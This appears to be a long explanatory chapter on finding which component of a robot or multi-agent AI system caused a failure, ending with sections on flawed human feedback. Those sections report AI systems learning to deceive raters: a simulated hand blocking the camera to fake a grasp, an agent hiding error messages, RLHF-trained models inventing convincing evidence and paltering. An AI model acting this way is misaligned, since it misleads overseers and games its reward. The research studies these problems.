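When repairs affect one another, the gain from each one depends on which others are already in place. The *Shapley value* is a rule from game theory for dividing the total gain among the repairs. Each repair's share is the gain from adding it to the repairs already made, averaged over every possible order of making them.

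Suppose a system has only a detector and a language model, with these results:

| Repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Detector | 60% |
| Language model | 50% |
| Both | 80% |

Repairing the detector first adds 10 percentage points, and then repairing the language model adds 20. In the reverse order, the language-model repair adds nothing and the detector repair adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, the detector's share is 20 points and the language model's is 10. These shares add up to the full gain of 30 points, whereas the gains from testing each repair alone add up to only 10.

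For n components, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, give the formula

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here v(S) is the system's success rate when the components in the set S have been replaced, |S| is the number of components in S, and the sum covers every set without component i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. If any one of three repairs would have fixed the blender caption, each component gets a third of the credit.

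Nobody can calculate these shares for the captioning system from the published figures. Three components have eight combinations of repairs, and Nushi and colleagues report only five: none, each one alone, and all three. They point out that detecting entanglement requires testing combinations, but they give no results for pairs. The missing figures could change the ranking. Both columns of invented figures below are consistent with the published results:

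| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory with detector and language model repaired | 70% | 82% |
| Satisfactory with detector and reranker repaired | 84% | 78% |
| Satisfactory with language model and reranker repaired | 75% | 75% |
| Detector's share of the gain | 10.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Language model's share | 2.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Reranker's share | 16.2 points | 11.2 points |

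In the first example, the combined gains are close to the sum of the single gains. In the second, the detector overtakes the reranker because its repair works much better once the language model's senseless captions are gone. Nushi and colleagues think the language model holds back improvements to the detector, but there is no way to tell by how much. At the same prices, testing the three pairs would have cost about $1,250 more if the researchers had reused the existing corrections to the detector and the language model.

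The number of combinations doubles with each added component. Yang and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four modules in software agents. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five. On a question-answering task, the planning component had a negative Shapley value, meaning that adding it lowered the agent's score on average. Testing ten components this way would require 1,024 combinations, which is feasible for some software but not for a robot that someone has to reset after every attempt. *VoLo* (2026) describes tests of a robot system that changed one component at a time, which takes far fewer runs but does not show the effect of changing two together.

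An engineer who can make only one repair doesn't need the Shapley value, because the results of single repairs are a better guide. For the captioning system, those results favour the reranker. In the two-component example, the language model's Shapley value is 10 points, but repairing it alone brings no improvement. Shapley values are more useful for dividing up a gain after several repairs, or for noticing that a component usually does harm.

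### Applying the method to robots

Component substitution requires separable components, outputs that people can read and correct, and a way to rerun the rest of the system. Nushi and colleagues also exclude systems in which later components send information back to earlier ones. A moving robot has this kind of feedback, because its movement changes what its camera records next.

Motor commands are again a difficult case. People could correct them by remote control or by guiding the arm by hand, but *RT-H* (2024) warns that both can be difficult for non-experts. A readable layer above the motor commands helps. In *Hi Robot* (2025), one network writes short instructions in ordinary language and another turns them into rapid movements. An owner could replace "pick up the bowl" with "pick up the mug" without knowing anything about motors.

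*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which a person replaced the network that gives the instructions. The robot then succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts, so the movement network could evidently do the tasks when given suitable instructions. However, the person could watch the robot and give a new instruction every two seconds, so some of the instructions may have made up for poor movements. The experiment shows that better instructions would be enough, but not that bad instructions caused all the earlier failures.

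Rerunning the system is even harder when it is a robot talking with people. *What Went Wrong and Why?* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Kamar and Horvitz of the captioning team, discusses a robot that gives directions in an office building. It calls crowd repair "not viable" for such extended interactions, because the method depends on rerunning the system quickly. If the robot had understood a visitor's first question, the visitor would have said something different next, and no recording contains that reply.

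Andrist and colleagues therefore returned to identifying the faulty component. A trained annotator rated 173 conversations and marked the robot's inappropriate or badly timed remarks. Two researchers who knew the system then identified the earliest component that had failed in each case. Non-experts could perhaps do the annotator's work, but not the researchers'. Andrist and colleagues also acknowledge that repairing the earliest faulty component may not improve the conversation.

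The owner of a robot arm has no conversation to reconstruct, but the arm's attempts vary by chance. A mug that slips once may not slip the next time, even without a repair. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a correction worked, so the owner would have to compare many attempts with and without it, as in the example of the two robots with equal success rates.

Those attempts are easy to run in a simulator. The simulator can also supply many of the corrections, because it contains the true position and identity of every object. In *HomeRobot* (2023), every policy did better when the simulator's object labels replaced the home robot's object detector. In *OA-WAM* (2026), a simulated robot succeeded in 90.5% of attempts with its normal perception, 91.9% with exact depth and 91.8% with exact object outlines. It succeeded in 93.1% with exact object positions, but the policy had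 also trained with them, so that figure combines the effects of repair and retraining.

Using a simulator to replace a component's output with the correct one can also distinguish between faults that produce the same behaviour. When a robot grasps the wrong object, it may have misidentified the objects or disregarded the instruction, and *ManipScope* (2026) acknowledges that the grasp alone doesn't show which. If a modular robot told to pick up a mug still reaches for a bowl after the simulator has labelled the mug correctly, the object detector can't be the only problem.

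Simulation is less suitable for faults that depend on friction, worn parts or soft materials, and a simulator can't determine whether an owner would be happy with how the robot put down her mug. She could watch a video of the simulated attempt and judge it herself, provided the simulation resembles what her robot would do. *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a test that reran a physical robot's recorded episodes in simulation. The simulated robot made the same grasp in 69.5% of the episodes that could be compared.

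When the simulator and the physical robot disagree that much, an attempt that failed on the physical robot may succeed in simulation with a correction because of the simulator, not the correction. Simulating the attempt both with and without the correction would separate the two effects. This would still test the correction only in simulation, so it would be sensible to try it on the physical robot a few times before paying for a new component.

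## Programs that name the faulty component

Component substitution needs someone to supply a correction and enough reruns to show whether it helped. A program that reads the robot's records can diagnose the fault directly, and some programs can also repair it. How often the diagnosis is right depends a good deal on what the records contain. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* measured this by having coding agents (language models that write and edit software) repair the programs of simulated robots.

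### The same failures in three kinds of report

In the experiments on feedback, Claude Opus 5 built a robot's program from ready-made skills, such as locating an object, grasping it and planning a movement. The program ran on four training layouts, the simulator produced a report, and Claude then edited the program. After up to five edits, the researchers generally kept the version that did best on five validation layouts and tested it on ten new ones.

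The initial programs were the same whichever kind of report the agent received:

- A per-episode report compared the scene at the start of an attempt with the scene at the end.
- A per-motion report described each movement of the arm or gripper.
- A per-skill report described each step of the program, including steps such as perception that don't move anything.

Success on the new layouts was as follows:

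| Task | Initial program | Per episode | Per motion | Per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hanging | 0% | 7% | 45% | 90% |
| Syringe packing | 0% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Gear meshing | 0% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| USB-C insertion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Cable routing | 17% | 17% | 0% | 27% |
| Average | 3% | 25% | 36% | 52% |

In tool hanging, the robot must put the ring of a wrench over a hook. With per-episode reports, the agent kept editing the final reach, although the error was an earlier wrong estimate of the ring's position. Per-skill reports include the result of each step, so they showed the wrong estimate. Per-motion reports leave out perception, so they showed the error only after the arm had moved to the wrong place.

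An appendix sets the different reports side by side. In one attempt, the gripper closed around the wrench, but the wrench never moved with the hand. The per-skill report lists this under the step that closes the gripper. A per-episode report has no entry for that step, so the agent would know only where the wrench ended up. (The appendix also swaps the tool-hanging figures for motion and skill reports, but the averages of 36% and 52% fit only the version in the table.)

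Syringe packing showed the opposite pattern, with much lower success for more detailed reports than for per-episode ones. The robot has to turn each of two 150-millimetre syringes upright and drop it through a 55-millimetre hole in a disposal box. Mistakes are obvious from the final scene, which explains why per-episode reports were enough, but not why success was so much lower with more detail.

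Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The final rule counts each syringe separately, but the researchers scored some of the per-skill runs under an earlier rule that counted one result per attempt. If the earlier rule required both syringes to go in, rescoring could raise the 50% success rate to at most 75%, so scoring can't explain the whole drop. The agent may also have missed the important fact because per-skill reports on this task were very long, but across eight kinds of report, length was only weakly related to success.

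The averages depend heavily on one task, tool hanging, which accounts for about 17 points of the 27-point gap between per-episode and per-skill reports. Without it, the three averages would be 29%, 34% and 42%. For gear meshing and USB-C insertion, a program usually solved all ten layouts or none, so testing it on ten gave little more information than testing it on one. The results support giving an agent some intermediate evidence, but they don't show that per-skill reports are best for every task.

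### Evidence the agent could use

The form of the evidence mattered as well as the amount. In another set of reports, the researchers kept the per-skill structure and changed how the reports described the scene:

| Description of the scene | Average success |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 19% |
| Positions in room coordinates | 30% |
| Positions and angles relative to the objects | 40% |
| The same, plus named parts such as the wrench's ring | 52% |

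In principle, the agent could use room coordinates to work out how far along the handle the robot gripped the wrench, but it often failed to do the geometry or didn't connect the result to a step in the program. When the report gave the distance along the handle directly, success at tool hanging rose from 25% to 63%.

The agents also differed in how much they improved after the same kind of report. In a separate comparison, where they could use skills written by experts, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 44% to 64% after two rounds of feedback, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 43% to 48%. An agent that writes a good first program is therefore not necessarily good at finding out why the program fails.

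No person gave feedback in these experiments, and the researchers leave human feedback to future work. The simulator had exact data on every position and contact, so even a per-episode report contained far more detail than an owner's verdict, including the distance and angle between the ring and the hook. The outcome-only report is the closest to an overall judgement, although it also gave the step at which a program had stopped with an error. Using it raised average success from 3% to 19%.

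A non-expert could still supply some of the more useful evidence. She can see that the gripper closed and the wrench stayed on the table, even if she can't measure the angle between a ring and a hook.

It also helps to tell the program what counts as success. In an early run of the USB-C task, the report showed the plug seated in the socket, but the attempt scored zero because the gripper was still holding the plug. After the researchers added the scoring rule to the instructions, all four attempts in the next batch succeeded. A program may likewise be unable to tell why an owner says "no" to a robot that has put her mug on the shelf but is still gripping it.

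### Choosing which module to retrain

The coding agents could edit any part of a program. In a robot with trained modules, something has to decide which module learns from each failure. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, describe a robot arm that first selects a grasp and then hands over to a policy, which does the rest of the task without changing its grip. Their method, GTP-FA, sorts failures into three types:

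- The gripper holds the object in the wrong place for the task, for example by covering the end of a hook that has to pull a cube.
- The grasp is unstable and the object slips or drops.
- The grasp is good enough, but the policy fails to complete the task.

To get training examples, the computer repeats the task 100 times with the same grasp and small random changes. Before using success rates to label the fault, it picks out grasps that are clearly in the wrong place. If the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time with one of the remaining grasps, the computer labels the policy as the cause of the failures. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time or less and the object slips or drops, it labels the grasp as the cause. It discards the cases in between or gives them a less definite label.

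Repeating a grasp holds one of the two components fixed, so this method can identify the faulty one mostly from success labels. Labelling 200 grasps this way takes 20,000 attempts, which is practical in a simulator but not in a kitchen.

The rule would also yield no clear examples of policy failure for a policy that fails with every grasp, because it attributes a failure to the policy only when the policy usually succeeds with the same grasp. If a clumsy movement shakes the object loose, the rule might even attribute that failure to the grasp.

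A neural network learns from these examples to estimate the probability of each type of failure after a single attempt. The probabilities then determine how strongly each module learns from it:

w_G = P(wrong place) + P(unstable)

w_P = P(policy)

Suppose the probabilities are 10%, 70% and 20%. Then w_G is 0.8 and w_P is 0.2, so the policy learns from this failure at a fifth of full strength. A second model learns to predict the risk that a grasp will be unstable, and the robot subtracts a multiple of that risk from the grasp's score. If it subtracts half the risk, a grasp that scores 0.9 with a risk of 0.7 drops to 0.55, and one that scores 0.7 with a risk of 0.1 drops to 0.65, so the robot now chooses the second grasp.

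GTP-FA also gives the policy extra practice where it is most likely at fault. In the versions that learn by trial and error, a fifth of later training attempts start from grasps that seem sound but from which the policy often fails.

### Whether the attribution made the difference

Xu and colleagues compared GTP-FA with π0.5, an end-to-end policy, on a physical robot. Both systems learned from the same 1,500 demonstrations. On five tasks, including stacking cubes and pouring from a cup, GTP-FA succeeded 76.8% of the time on average and π0.5 succeeded 11.2% of the time, with 50 attempts at each task.

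That is a large improvement, but it does not show how much the attribution contributed. GTP-FA also added a program that proposes grasps and a vision-language model that rules out unsuitable ones, while π0.5 had to generate its own grasps. Grasping failures fell from 161 of 250 attempts to 19, and policy failures from 48 to 32. A good grasp selector might have achieved much of this improvement without any attribution. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of attribution from that of grasp selection.

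Their simulated experiments are more informative. On two tasks, they varied the attribution while keeping the amount of training the same. One version of the policy learned by trial and error, using PPO, and another learned by copying demonstrations.

| Training | Trial and error | Copying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 31.8% | 23.0% |
| Both modules updated without attribution | 51.6% | 24.4% |
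| GTP-FA with attributions shuffled among the failures | 24.0% | 16.1% |
| GTP-FA | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| GTP-FA with attributions from simulator data | 80.4% | 72.0% |

The shuffled version had the same mix of attributions as GTP-FA, but attached them to the wrong failures. It did worse than the original policy, so confident but wrong attribution can be worse than none. The version in the last row replaced the neural network with fixed rules that could use the simulator's exact data. It did only slightly better than GTP-FA, which suggests that more accurate attribution would have added little on these two tasks.

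Updating only one module often lowered success. Across eight simulated tasks, changing only the grasp selection reduced the trial-and-error policy's final success by 38.7 percentage points on average, and changing only the policy's training reduced it by 28.1. One possible reason is that new grasps put the policy in positions it was not trained on. Correctly naming the faulty module is therefore not enough if the other module must also adapt to the repair.

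To check the attributions, two of the researchers watched videos of the failures and sorted them into categories without seeing the network's answers. With unclear cases counted as errors, the network was right about 138 of 150 simulated failures and 49 of 58 failures on the physical robot. Both researchers had helped design the categories, so an outsider might have sorted some of the failures differently.

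GTP-FA has no option for "something else" besides its three types. If a camera fault sends the gripper to the wrong place, GTP-FA will still attribute the failure to the grasp or the policy, and that component will learn from a failure it did not cause. Droidlet's questions also lacked a "something else" option.

### When both modules report success

A robot sometimes fails even when each module does what its designer asked. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, studied a robot that finds and greets a person, works out which object (in this case a vehicle) the person is asking about, moves to a suitable place and presents it. The task involves six handovers from one skill to the next.

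The robot failed 10 of 20 simulated attempts. In 6 of those failures, the modules on both sides of the handoff reported success, so a program that relied on their reports would have found nothing wrong.

In the handoff from navigation to greeting, for example, the navigation module stopped when the robot reached the right position, but the greeting module also needed the robot to face the person. In a separate test of this handoff, 8 of 10 attempts failed before Li and colleagues added the robot's direction to the conditions for stopping.

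Their program looks for such gaps by comparing what the modules report with its own reconstruction of the scene. It uses rules for positions and movements, and a model that can interpret images for visual conditions. Each pattern of evidence leads to a repair:

| Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|
| The first module reports success but has not achieved its result | Change its rule for stopping |
| It has achieved its result, but a condition for the next module does not hold | Add that condition to the handoff |
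| Both report success and all listed conditions hold, but the combined step fails | Add the missing condition, or allow finer movements |
| The handoff was sound, but the next module fails during its work | Improve that module |
| A condition holds at first and then lapses, for example because the person walks away | Keep checking the condition |

The program recommended improving a skill itself for only one of the ten simulated failures. For another, it gave no diagnosis because there was too little evidence. Most of the rest came from the conditions for passing control between skills. Asking people which component was faulty would not have revealed this. If the robot greets a visitor with its back turned, the visitor may well blame the greeting module, and engineers could then retrain a module that already works.

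Adding a condition doesn't always help. Before presenting the vehicle, the robot had to stop within a zone 30 centimetres deep, but its smallest step was 20 centimetres. That left a margin of 10 centimetres, about the size of its usual movement error. The robot already had the correct target position but couldn't reach it reliably. The zone for greeting was 40 centimetres deep, which left twice the margin, so one corrective step was usually enough.

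Li and colleagues can measure the zone and the step before running the full task, and use them to predict which repair could work. This is more useful to an engineer than the name of a module. But the measurements came from simulation, and the physical robot's estimate of its own position could drift by 10 to 20 centimetres, which is half to all of the 20-centimetre margin for greeting.

They also ran eight attempts on the physical robot. Three failed completely or partly, and in two of these the program and a human attributed the failure to the same cause. In one failure at the greeting, both modules had again reported success, and the program correctly traced the failure to an unmet condition between them. Three failures are too few to estimate the program's accuracy, but they show that the problem also occurs on a physical robot.

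### Finding the decisive error in a team of language models

When a team of language-model agents fails, it can be similarly hard to tell which agent was at fault. One agent may plan, another search the web and a third read files. These failures are easier to study in bulk because the agents leave a written log of everything they did. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, used such logs to build Who&When, a dataset of 184 labelled failures from 127 systems.

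Each label names an agent and the step at which it made the *decisive error*. Let Z be 1 if the team fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a log τ, an error by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

where τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the log as it would have continued if that step had been right. If several errors meet this test, the label goes to the earliest.

Suppose a search agent looks up the wrong year and a checking agent approves the result. If correcting either step would have produced the right answer, both errors are decisive, and the fault is assigned to the search agent because it acted first. This rule makes the labels consistent, but the earliest error may not be the best one to repair. For the caption about a non-existent blender, the fault would be assigned to the visual detector, although repairing the reranker helped more across all the photographs.

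The definition also assumes that the later agents respond correctly to the corrected step. Real agents might make a new mistake, as the captioning system did when it produced a worse caption from a more accurate word list.

Three experts in AI agents labelled the failures by reading the logs. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a combined total of almost half an hour per failure. Each was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. They reviewed one another's uncertain cases, sometimes disagreed, and discussed them until they reached a consensus. When several agents had made mistakes, the annotators had to decide which mistake was the most serious, and Zhang and colleagues admit this can be subjective. A robot's owner would find the task harder without the complete written record that the experts had.

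Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o, in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
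| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The figures are averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the team's task. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, presumably because the model could compare the agents' behaviour. But this method was worse than chance at finding the step, and the best method for steps was barely better than chance. Accuracy for steps fell almost to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

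The answers were more useful taken together. Across all the failures of one hand-designed system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A developer could use this to decide which agent to examine first, though ranking repairs by number of failures can still give the wrong order, as it did for Robot B.

GPT-4o is now an old model. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a more recent benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* by Mengzhuo Chen and colleagues. Programs that had the full record of each run found the decisive step in only about a third of failures. The two benchmarks contain different failures, so the difference between 14% and a third does not measure how much the models have improved.

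TRACE did much better on synthetic conversations, but it had a user's complaint to start from, a clue that is missing when a team only returns a wrong answer.

Researchers have also tried to improve on a single reading of the log. Guo and colleagues describe one method that trains a model on failures with known causes, including some that the researchers created by inserting faults. Another method edits a message or plan and reruns the team to see whether the suspected error mattered. The rerun is a form of component substitution, and it can show that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

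### Giving each component its own score

A developer who wants to train the agents may not need to name a single culprit. Guo and colleagues give each role in a team a penalty based on its share of failed steps:

c = −(failed steps that belong to the role) / (all steps that belong to the role)

A step counts as failed here if, according to the record of the run, it caused a failure. Suppose one agent designs a workflow of five steps and another carries out three of them. If one of those three causes the failure, the designer's penalty is −1/5 and the other agent's is −1/3. Both are penalised because the step may have been badly designed, badly carried out or both. The computer adds the penalty to other terms, including the score for the team's final answer.

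This adds almost no work because the system already keeps the record. But if every step appears to work and the final answer is wrong, every component's penalty is zero and only the shared terms remain. The same would happen with a robot whose vision module labels a bowl as a mug with high confidence.

Guo and colleagues trained small language models with this method on tasks involving documents, charts, code and finance. Average accuracy for one model rose from 32.1% to 34.9% when a single role learned, and to 37.1% when several roles learned together. This suggests that training more than one component is worthwhile. Both versions used the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

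Optimas, a method by Shirley Wu and colleagues that Guo and colleagues also describe, uses the final outcome more directly. For each component, it learns a *local reward*, a score for that component's own output. It evaluates an output by running the later components from that point and checking the results.

Suppose a question-answering system has one component that writes search queries and another that writes answers. The first component proposes two queries for the same question. The computer runs the rest of the system ten times with each, and gets seven correct answers with query A and three with query B. The local reward model learns to score A above B. Ten runs per query are weak evidence about a single pair, but the model can learn from many pairs. Once it has learned which kinds of query tend to lead to good answers, it can score a new query without running the rest of the system.

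The local reward estimates how well things will go after a component's output, just as Q does after an action. Unlike Q, it belongs to a particular component, which can learn from it even if backpropagation cannot pass through the rest of the system. Nobody has to decide which component was at fault in any one failure.

The scores are valid only for the later components that produced the outcomes. For example, query B might retrieve a long document that the current answer writer handles badly. With a better answer writer, B could be the better query, and a reward model that still scores A higher would limit the system's performance. The computer must therefore update the local rewards as the other components change.

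In principle, a person's overall judgement could replace the correct answer as the final outcome. An owner could then help train her robot's vision module just by saying whether the robot had fetched the right mug. But the comparison between two queries took 20 runs, so a robot would need to make 20 attempts from the same starting position, and each attempt would need a judgement. Local rewards are therefore much better suited to software than to a home robot, unless a simulator can supply the attempts and a reward model can supply most of the judgements.

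## When the person watching is mistaken

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp on the rater's screen, so she preferred it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The example comes from the same work as Hopper's backflip.

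Training strengthened whatever behaviour people preferred, and covering an object probably takes less precision than gripping it, so the hand did not need a motive to learn to cover objects. Error routing does not help with such a fault because it starts only after somebody notices a failure, and even Droidlet's attentive workers missed more than half of the known language errors.

### A worse robot with better ratings

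Suppose two new robots, C and D, fetch mugs. Robot D is worse, but many of its failures look like successes, such as when it brings a mug that looks like the right one.

| | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 70% | 50% |
| Fails visibly | 30% | 15% |
| Fails but looks successful | 0% | 35% |
| Raters approve | 70% | 85% |

Training on approval therefore favours the worse robot, and so does training on comparisons. If a rater sees one attempt by each robot, only D's looks successful in 25.5% of pairs (0.85 × 0.3), and only C's does in 10.5% (0.7 × 0.15). Excluding ties, D wins 71% of the time, whereas C would win 70% if the rater could see everything.

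Asking more people to watch the same videos would not help, because they would all approve the same hidden failures. If a second camera exposed at least 16 of the 35 hidden failures in every 100 attempts, D's approval would fall below 70% and the ranking would reverse.

An easier check is to inspect a few approved attempts closely. Of D's 85 approved attempts, 35 are failures, so a random sample of ten will include at least one failure more than 99% of the time. A sample that small is enough to show that the ratings are unreliable, but not to measure how unreliable they are.

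### Training on what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. They make four assumptions:

- The policy has full information about the situation, but the person sees only part of it, such as a video or a log.
- From what she sees, she forms a belief about what happened, and she values the attempt at the average total reward under that belief.
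- She chooses between attempts according to the Bradley–Terry model, using those averages.
- The computer treats her choices as if she had seen everything.

With unlimited comparisons, the computer learns how good each attempt looks to her, and it trains the policy to look as good as possible. Let J be a policy's true average reward and J_obs the average reward that the person believes she is seeing. Then

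J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates attempts and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them.

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can fall short of the best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy has a higher E⁺ than the best policy and looks better. In *overjustification*, it has a lower E⁻ than the best policy but actually performs worse, because it spends effort making its good work visible.

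They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best and the best policy does not look best. The proof also assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the person. The learned policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

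Robot D shows deceptive inflation relative to C if raters believe what they see. As an example of overjustification, suppose a robot earns 10 points for putting a mug away but loses 2 if it first carries the mug to the owner in the next room to show her. If she thinks a robot working unseen succeeds only 60% of the time, she values the unseen job at 6 points and the displayed one at 8, so the robot learns to interrupt her with every mug. It would stop only if she thought a robot working unseen succeeded more than 80% of the time.

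In Lang and colleagues' examples, a software agent installs programs while a person reads the log. The agent learns to hide error messages if she trusts a silent log too much, and to print long reports she doesn't want if she trusts it too little.

General suspicion does not correct the rater's mistake. If she assumes that only half of all successful-looking attempts are real, she values C at 0.35 and D at 0.425, so she still prefers D. She needs to know that D in particular is unreliable. If she knows that 50 of its 85 successful-looking attempts are real, she correctly values it at 0.85 × 50/85 = 0.5. A perfectly rational person who knows exactly how the policy behaves could rate the robot without watching it. Lang and colleagues confirm that the error disappears for such a person, but they call this case unrealistic.

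### When more information removes the error

The computer could also correct for the person's limited view if it knew how she forms her beliefs. This can fail when she can't tell two outcomes apart. Suppose a real grasp and a faked one look identical to her, and she always thinks there is an 80% chance that the grasp is real. If a real grasp is worth 1 point to her and a fake is worth 0, she values what she sees at 0.8. She would also value it at 0.8 if a real grasp were worth 0.75 and a fake were worth 1 (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1). Her answers would be the same in both cases, and a computer that settled on the second set of values would teach the robot to fake grasps.

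Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It is the set of changes to the total rewards that could come from changing the rewards of single situations, but that leave all the person's averages the same. This set is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** contains her beliefs and **Γ** adds up the rewards of single situations. If it contains only zero, her choices determine the total rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. In the grasping example, filming some attempts from an angle that exposes the fake would remove the ambiguity, as long as she doesn't value the angle itself.

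In four small tests with a simulated person, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that took her beliefs into account found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small errors when there is no ambiguity. But the tests relied on knowing her beliefs exactly, and nobody knows a robot owner's beliefs that well, so improving the person's view, as the white lines did, is more practical.

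### Approval without correctness

The comparison method that taught Hopper its backflip became a standard way to train chatbots, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes people worse at judging the chatbots' output.

They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

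For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. The model's correctness barely changed on either task, but people's judgements did:

| | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
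| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, and its programs often passed the raters' simple tests too. The programs were also harder to read. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence.

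These results now look less general than they did in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the passages were cut so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the passage at all. The language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could earn more reward mainly by becoming more persuasive.

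When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues' raters did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens when a reward model can check the facts. It is better evidence about cases like the simulated hand, where the picture did not show what was really happening.

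Later work suggests that satisfaction and honesty also conflict outside that setup. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements).

One remedy is to postpone the judgement. *RLHS* (2025) describes training on feedback given after a simulation of what happens next. People were marginally more satisfied at first with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but the chatbot trained with hindsight did better on standard tests for invented facts and flattery. A robot's owner could likewise wait until she next opens the cupboard to judge how it put away her mug. She would then notice if the mug was chipped or was a lookalike, though she might remember nothing else about the attempt.

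### Errors that more raters cannot remove

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the robot, such as looking away or pressing the wrong button. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With 25 raters, it is right more than 99% of the time.

Combining real raters' judgements improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent, because they share some errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in 1,918 sentences written by AI. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. The majority of about 5.5 raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with the 90% that independent errors would allow. Some sentences are harder than others, so people tend to get the same ones wrong.

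For numerical ratings, a standard formula shows the limit. If each rating has an error variance of σ² and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as the number of raters grows, but the first doesn't. With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of raters is only as accurate as 3.3 independent ones, and five raters achieve most of that improvement. Beyond five, money is better spent on a second camera or longer viewing time than on more raters with the same view.

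Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. They might all miss Robot D's hidden failures and approve its behaviour, and their perfect agreement would look like reliability.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that the inconsistent raters in two datasets of judgements about chatbots leaned systematically in one direction. Removing those raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right, but if the inconsistent ratings had been random noise, they should mostly have cancelled out.

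### Helping people to judge

An obvious aid is a program that checks the work and shows the rater the results. Jain and colleagues tried nine versions of this assistant and focused on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On these, the assistant alone was right about 60% of the time, and people without help 69.3%.

Only the version that showed search results and quotations from web pages, without a verdict, significantly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. People who saw this evidence did better than those without help when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was correct but lowered accuracy when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

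In a later round, the evidence no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and a version with the verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. These people came from the same pool but had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. A robot's owner will also get practice, so an aid that helps in the first week needs testing again later.

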